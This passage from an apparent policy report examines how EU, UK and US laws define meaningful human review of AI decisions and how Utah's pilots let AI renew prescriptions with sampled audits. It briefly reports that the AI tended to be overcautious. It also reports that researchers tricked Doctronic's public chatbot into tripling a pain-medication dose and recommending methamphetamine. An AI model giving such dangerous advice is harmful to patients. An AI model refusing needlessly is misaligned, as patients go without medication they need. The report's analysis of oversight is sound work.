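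Awareness is a weak protection. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken AI training still did much worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong. An employer could show an inspector a training course, a manual and an override button, and still have reviewers who miss most of the AI's mistakes. Article 14 sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. Results from a test with planted errors would be much better evidence of effective oversight, but the article doesn't specifically require them.

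The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Working separately stops the reviewers from influencing each other, but Edakoth and colleagues found that people also accept some of the false matches that machines make.

Companies don't have to comply with any of this yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, partly because of delays in writing the technical standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

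Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover a hiring tool already on the market in December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer could avoid the rules by keeping an old tool, though this will be difficult with tools built on language models that change every few months.

The amendment also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required organisations to take measures to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. Organisations must now support the development of that understanding, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

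### When a score is the decision

Until the postponed rules apply, the EU's main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

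Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European data protection regulators say in their guidelines that a "token gesture" of human review doesn't take a decision outside the article. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber hadn't shown their part to be more than symbolic, so the burden of proof fell on the company.

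Another way round the article was for one company to calculate a score and another to formally make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a woman's score, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had no effective way to get an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could deny having made a decision.

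The ruling makes the pattern of decisions important. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. As with the police in Durham, frequent agreement with the score is weak evidence on its own. Cases where other evidence in the file contradicted a poor score would be more informative. If the bank refused those applicants too, its officers were probably following the score.

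Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the same court explained what this means in a case about an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that handing over a mathematical formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

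A counterfactual explanation like this would have helped the job applicant an AI rejected for taking time off to raise a child. The employer could have produced one by rerunning her application without the break to see whether the result changed.

The right to learn about the logic behind a decision is clearest when the decision was automated. If a recruiter made the judgement, the applicant may learn less about the AI that influenced the recruiter. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. When an organisation makes a significant decision about a person on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person is entitled to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. Because Article 86 depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

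### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

Britain still distinguishes between automated and human decisions but has relaxed its rules on automated ones. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. An organisation no longer needs one of the EU's exceptions before it lets AI make a significant decision about someone, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The new Article 22C, in force since February 2026, requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

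These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, though it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling the person, and ministers can add to the definition. The organisation first assesses whether a human was meaningfully involved. If it wrongly concludes that its recruiter was, it won't send the applicant the notice that might have led her to object.

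In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report that addresses the recruiter's position. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The report only makes recommendations to the government, so an employer can ignore it for now.

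Public bodies also have an older duty to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock said in a 1976 House of Lords case that a court should consider whether a minister had done this. The newly elected leaders of the council in Tameside, near Manchester, had dropped a plan to end selective schooling. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan, and the Lords ruled against him.

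Suppose a benefits officer stops someone's payments after reading an AI's one-paragraph summary. Under the Tameside duty, her inquiries matter more than her signature, and a court can examine what material she had when she decided. However, judges give public bodies a lot of freedom over how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. An officer who read the summary and two of the five documents behind it might well meet that standard. The duty doesn't apply to private employers.

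### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check an AI's advice can determine whether the software is a medical device. A law from 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software qualifies if it meets all four of these conditions:

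- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

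An AI that reads mammograms is therefore a device, no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its results. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history may be exempt. Software for patients doesn't qualify, because the exemption requires a professional who can judge the advice.

The FDA also doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, urgent decision, because she is unlikely to have enough time. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce its medical device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but it would if the same software predicted trouble within the next 24 hours.

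The agency bases this partly on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists did rely more on AI under a time limit. But the radiologists in the mammogram study accepted many wrong suggestions without any emergency, so doctors may not check the AI's suggestions even when they have time.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what data and methods the software uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor any missing or unexpected data for her patient, without overwhelming her with detail. Developers may need to test whether users understand this information. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can try to meet the condition in other ways.

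The fourth condition concerns what the developer intended the software to let doctors do, so a program could meet it even if every doctor in a hospital accepts its advice without reading it. The guidance also leaves open how well an LLM could meet the condition. A doctor could check an LLM's links to guidelines and test results. The FDA thinks it would help her to see "how the logic was applied" to her patient, but the LLM's written reasons might not show this.

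### Refusing treatment and firing workers

Some states require a clinician's judgement when an insurer could save money by refusing care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Any AI that insurers use in these reviews must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely only on group data. Arizona went further in 2026 by requiring an insurer's medical director to personally review each such denial, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

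A licence on the form doesn't prove that any of this happened. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using software, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Timing records can show that a review was too short, but a long review could still be careless, so an inspector would also want to see which of the patient's records the doctor opened.

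California will apply a similar idea to work when SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker receives a written notice afterwards and can ask for a description of the data the system used.

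A duty to corroborate improves on a duty to approve because it requires evidence from outside the AI. But it may lead a reviewer to look for support and stop when she finds some. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a man for long idle periods. His supervisor may open his personnel file and find three earlier warnings, all generated by the same system. The warnings support the recommendation, but they are hardly independent of it. She would learn more by asking him what he was doing during those periods, or by checking whether his scanner was broken.

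An employer might also deny that it relied primarily on the system. Workers can't sue under the law, and penalties are at most $500 per violation, so enforcement depends largely on whether officials investigate.

California's new privacy rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more fully. They cover significant decisions about people, including hiring, that larger businesses make without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet this test is exempt from the rules, so it has a strong reason to keep evidence that they do.

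### Colorado's burden of proof

Colorado's new law is broader, because it also covers AI that only advises. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to AI output that "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. From 1 January 2027, an organisation that uses such a system must tell people so. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must also explain the AI's role within 30 days.

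The law excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. But a summary can influence a decision as strongly as a score. For example, a recruiter may reject an applicant because the summary left out her best project.

Employers could have avoided the law by claiming that their recruiters ignored the scores, so the state's attorney general adopted rules in November to make that harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes them. A score, ranking or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

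- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out a review of their own
- had expertise in the subject.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top candidate on a ranked list cannot.

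A decision that went against the AI's output also counts as evidence of independence. This makes sense if the decision concerns the same applicant, since an AI can hardly have caused a rejection it advised against. Decisions about other applicants would be less convincing, because recruiters could build up a record of independence by overruling the AI in cases that didn't matter.

Businesses objected to an October draft of the rules. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the presumption went further than the statute and that companies should have at least a year to prepare. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise wouldn't bind the office later. The complaint about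 time is reasonable, since employers got the final wording about six weeks before the law takes effect.

If an applicant objects to a decision and requests a review, employers who can't rebut the presumption must offer "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, understands the AI's limits and main factors, and "does not default to the system output". According to Staney, the employer has 45 days to complete the review, and AI may not assist in it. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also set out when a company can refuse.

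Nobody can enforce these duties yet. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over the law that this one replaced, and a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. After that, only the attorney general will be able to enforce them, and companies will have 60 days to correct a violation.

| Law | Who must do what | From when | What would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
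| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers make high-risk AI possible to oversee; users appoint competent overseers | December 2027 or August 2028 | Design documents, training records, tests with planted errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations avoid fully automated significant decisions unless an exception applies | May 2018 | What reviewers examined, and what they did when the file contradicted the score |
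| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Organisations inform people about fully automated significant decisions and let them contest these | February 2026 | Notices and records of appeals, or proof that a person was meaningfully involved |
| FDA guidance | Developers let clinicians check the basis of advice, or treat the software as a device | January 2026, under a 2016 law | Labelling, study results, usability tests |
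| California and Arizona insurance laws | Clinicians judge whether to deny care | January 2025 in California, 2026 in Arizona | Which records the clinician opened, and for how long |
| California SB 947 | Employers corroborate AI output before punishing or dismissing workers | July 2027 | Evidence that doesn't come from the same system |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Organisations disclose the AI's influence and offer human review | January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Evidence of independent review, time, authority and expertise |

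### A rejected applicant and a ten-second look

Suppose an employer's AI gives each of 300 applicants a score out of 100. One applicant gets 41, mainly because she took three years off to raise a child. A recruiter opens her file, looks at the score for ten seconds and rejects her without reading anything else. She may have a claim for sex discrimination whether the recruiter or the AI made the decision. Her rights under the laws on human review depend on where she applied.

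In the EU, the rejection would almost certainly count as solely automated under the GDPR, because the recruiter considered only the score. The employer would need one of the exceptions, and might argue that automated screening was necessary before it could offer anyone a contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, this may be true for a company with tens of thousands of applications, but people could manage to read 300. If the exception did apply, the applicant could still demand that a person reconsider her. She could also ask how the AI had used her data, and a truthful answer would include the career break. If an outside company had produced the score and the employer nearly always followed it, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that she could demand an explanation from that company too.

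From December 2027, she could also rely on the AI Act if its rules cover the tool. The employer would have to tell her that it was using high-risk AI and explain the AI's part in the decision. A ten-second review isn't automatically a breach, since Article 14 sets no minimum time. But if the employer expected the recruiter to get through all 300 files in an hour, it would struggle to argue that he had the support he needed to oversee the tool.

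In the UK, a ten-second look at a score would probably not be meaningful involvement either, but the employer could still reject her this way without an exception, as long as it hadn't used especially sensitive data. It would have to tell her about the automated decision and let her contest it before a person. The Tameside duty wouldn't help her against a private company, and it generally wouldn't help her against a public body either, because courts generally treat ordinary hiring by public bodies as a private matter.

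Colorado law would presume that the score influenced the rejection, because the recruiter saw it while he was deciding. The employer could not rebut this, because the recruiter looked at no other information. The employer would have to give her an explanation within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required the employer to disclose her score and the specific reasons for the rejection, including anything the AI had inferred about her. She could then ask for a human review without AI. But rejecting her in ten seconds would not in itself break the law, and she couldn't sue under that law if the employer ignored her request.

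The result changes if the recruiter looked at the score for ten seconds and then spent twenty minutes on the candidate's CV and work samples. In the EU and the UK, the employer could probably show that the recruiter made the decision, and the candidate would lose most of the rights that depend on the decision being automated. Colorado law would still presume that the score influenced him, but his notes and the time he spent would probably be enough to rebut that presumption.

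The score of 41 may still have affected how he read her CV. In Yan's experiment, people were much more likely to copy an AI's misleading advice if they saw it before recording their own answer. A recruiter could spend twenty minutes finding reasons to agree with a score, and the file would still look like a record of an independent review.

The employer could avoid this by hiding the score until he has recorded his decision. Colorado's presumption, as Staney quotes it, covers output that the employer reviews before or during the decision, so it does not seem to apply to a score he sees only afterwards. If he then changed his mind because of the score, the score would have influenced the decision, and the record of his first answer would show this.

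## Where has an AI been allowed to judge alone?

Utah has a law that can remove human judgement from a decision, whereas most laws on human review are meant to keep it. In 2024 the state's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company, for up to a year at a time, to find out whether the rule is still needed. The agency that enforces the rule has to agree. Under several of the resulting agreements, an AI could eventually treat patients without a doctor reviewing each case.

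### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, signed the first agreement about prescriptions in October 2025. Its text, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the AI issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. It covers more than 170 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

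Patients prove who they are and photograph the pill bottle, and the software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose. The chatbot then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and whether the treatment is working. If the answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Cases that are complicated or involve conflicting information go to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

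The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The AI is therefore only an adviser in the first phase. In the second, its judgement takes effect before anyone has reviewed the case, and in the third, nobody reviews most cases.

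Doctronic's chief executive and another founder co-wrote its main evidence, a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing someone who feels ill is a different task from renewing a prescription, where the danger is often that the patient feels fine but should stop taking the drug.

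Utah's programme went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January. Federal law also restricts prescribing, and Utah can't waive it, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use, and recommended suspending it immediately. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal.

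In *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, Constantin (2026) described a chatbot that renews prescriptions "without a doctor", but the pilot was still decision support, at least in April. The state has since made it harder for the AI to leave that phase. Originally it needed 250 prescriptions of any kind, so it could have qualified mostly on statins and then renewed blood thinners alone. Now it needs 250 for each group of drugs, and the Utah Office of AI Policy must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026. It doesn't renew automatically, and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't announce a renewal.

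### A name on the prescription

A physician's name appears on every renewal, even in the later phases, when that physician may never have seen the case. Under the agreement, the state won't take action for unlicensed or unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched".

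Patients keep their right to sue. According to the FAQ, companies must also insure against harm from the AI or be able to cover it themselves. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praises the state for settling responsibility in advance, so that clinicians can take part without risking their licences. This is fair to physicians, who shouldn't lose a licence over a case the system never showed them. But it also leaves little threat of professional discipline, which is one of the usual reasons doctors are careful about what they sign.

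### An AI that examines the patient

In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a one-year programme in which an AI examines patients and starts treatment. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), customers of Nolla Health pay $4.99 a month for an app, scan their faces and answer questions about their medical history. The AI scores the severity of their acne and chooses from eight topical treatments.

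Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. They review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after the pharmacy has them, and then at least 10% of the total each month. The AI can't treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the possible side effects were limited to irritation and dryness. If that is right, a wrong prescription will usually mean some discomfort and a few weeks of using a cream that doesn't work, which is much less serious than a mistake with a blood thinner.

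That month, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that it was one of three new pilots that could eventually run without human review.

The pilots use different tests to decide when doctors can review less of the AI's work. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs physicians to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. But if physicians would approve 99.5% of all requests anyway, an AI that approved everything would probably pass both tests.

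The acne programme has a lower threshold, requiring Nolla to reach only 95% agreement. Its test is arguably better, though, because Nolla must also never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. An AI that approved everyone would fail that test if enough patients had hard stops.

### Diabetic eye disease

Eye screening has a longer record and much better evidence. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. The software's result is either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient doesn't and should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result. It doesn't look for glaucoma or any other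 eye disease.

Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues published the trial behind the decision in 2018. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. About 24% of the patients had more than mild disease. The software detected 87.2% of them and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. At these rates, among 1,000 similar patients, it would miss about 31 cases and refer about 71 people unnecessarily.

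The 31 would wait a year for their next screening, which is a serious delay. But many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined. A later trial, ACCESS, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during an ordinary clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. So even though the AI misses one case in eight, it can find far more disease than a more accurate examination that most patients skip.

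The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the system as intended, and carries malpractice insurance to cover this. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do the same. The clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to pass on a referral. This is a cleaner arrangement than Utah's, because nobody has to put their name to a judgement they didn't make. Accepting liability is also easier for the maker here, because the software is limited to one question and the company knows from a trial roughly how often it will be wrong.

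### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own only if it finds nothing abnormal. A radiologist reads all the others, so the AI can never report on its own that a patient is ill.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of these abnormal, and the AI flagged 1,090. The hospitals' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%, though radiologists may leave out findings they consider unimportant.

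To be this cautious, the AI had to pass most of the normal X-rays to radiologists too. It cleared only 120 of 429, which would have saved the radiologists about 8% of their work. It also cleared the ten abnormal X-rays it missed, one of which showed something critical, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. That share would be lower in a healthier population, because these hospitals had an unusually high proportion of abnormal images. Nobody's treatment depended on the AI's reports, so the study can't show whether patients would have come to harm.

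The table sets out the conditions attached to each case.

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne treatment | Diabetic eye screening | Normal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Renewals of listed drugs, with no change of dose | Eight skin treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne | One disease, with two possible results | Only X-rays with nothing abnormal |
| Evidence | 500 urgent-care cases, a different task | Clinicians reviewed the plan; the state's FAQ mentions no trial | Trial with 900 patients before authorisation | Stored X-rays from 1,529 patients, published after certification |
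| Who answers for errors | The company, plus a named physician whom the state largely shields from discipline | The company, plus a named physician | The maker, if the clinic uses the system as intended | The maker for defects, the hospital for negligent use |
| When a person takes over | Complex or conflicting information, or on request | Hard stops, or on request | A positive result or unusable photographs | Anything the AI doesn't clear |
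| Checks afterwards | Every renewal for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Every prescription for 400 patients, then at least 10% a month | No routine second reading; the maker reports serious problems to the FDA | Up to the hospital, which can re-read stored images |

### Is a renewal a medical decision?

Supporters of the Utah pilots point first to patients who can't get a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. When a renewal takes too long, people run out of pills. In the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), one of Doctronic's founders blames patients' failure to take their medication for more than $100 billion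 a year in avoidable costs. A chatbot is also available at night and asks every patient the same questions.

The medical board disputes that renewals are routine. Its letter describes each one as a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust the dose, notice a side effect or realise that the drug has stopped helping. Patients who renew without this "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record one member's objection in June that the work had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board that month to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for a suspension.

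The board describes what a renewal ought to involve, while Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient. If that is the alternative, a chatbot that asks about side effects could be an improvement, even if it is worse than a careful doctor. The pilot isn't well designed to settle this, because it compares the AI with physicians who know their reviews are part of an experiment and are probably more careful than a busy doctor clearing a list of refills.

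The results so far are reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement between the AI and a clinician that posed more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI tended to be overcautious.

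Security is a separate worry. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The renewal system has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks, and it can't change a dose. But a patient who badly wants a drug might lie to it about side effects, as patients also do to doctors.

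### Can an audit replace reviewing every case?

Both Utah programmes end with doctors checking a small sample. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets five dangerously wrong. A doctor who reviews a random 10% has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). After six months at the same rate, her chance of having seen at least one rises to 96%. By then the AI has made 30 dangerous mistakes, and an average of 27 have gone unreviewed.

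Auditing a sample of cases can show that a system is making mistakes, but it does little for the patients those mistakes harm. The company can partly make up for this by searching its records for similar cases whenever an audit finds a mistake, but only if there is still time to act. A monthly audit of 30-day renewals may reach a case after the patient has taken the last pill. The delay hardly matters for acne cream, but a patient on a blood thinner may already have had a stroke or a bleed.

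The auditor also needs evidence to check the AI's decision against. A radiologist who re-reads a stored X-ray sees the same image the AI did and can reach her own view, but a physician who audits a renewal sees only a conversation that the AI conducted. If the AI never asked about dizziness, or the patient misunderstood the question, the record will still look sound. The company could phone a few patients from each sample and take their histories again, which would cost more than reading transcripts but might find mistakes that transcripts can't show.

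With a purely random sample, the doctor also spends most of their time on easy cases. It would make more sense to check a much larger share of the cases that involve risky drugs or that the AI only just approved, and to keep a smaller random sample to catch unexpected problems. The sample should also include refusals, since an overcautious AI can leave people without their medication. Doctronic's monthly reports have to cover refusals.

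Doctronic's own physicians review its AI's decisions, and the company can move to lighter supervision only if they agree with the AI. This doesn't mean they are dishonest, but an outside reviewer would be more convincing. The state has started to bring in independent evaluators to examine decision logs and stress-test the systems. It also has a rule for pilots like Nolla's, which is sensible because an audit alone may produce only a report. If there is a severe adverse event or critical failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and every prescription goes back under human review.

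Sampling therefore seems a reasonable substitute for full review where cases are numerous and similar, a single mistake does limited harm, and someone can later find out the right answer. Acne treatment meets most of these conditions, and so does eye screening if clinics re-read some of the negative photographs. The pump company's hazard analyses meet none of them. There are only thirty files a year, so a 10% sample would be three, a missed hazard can kill, and reviewers have no stored image to check an analysis against for completeness.
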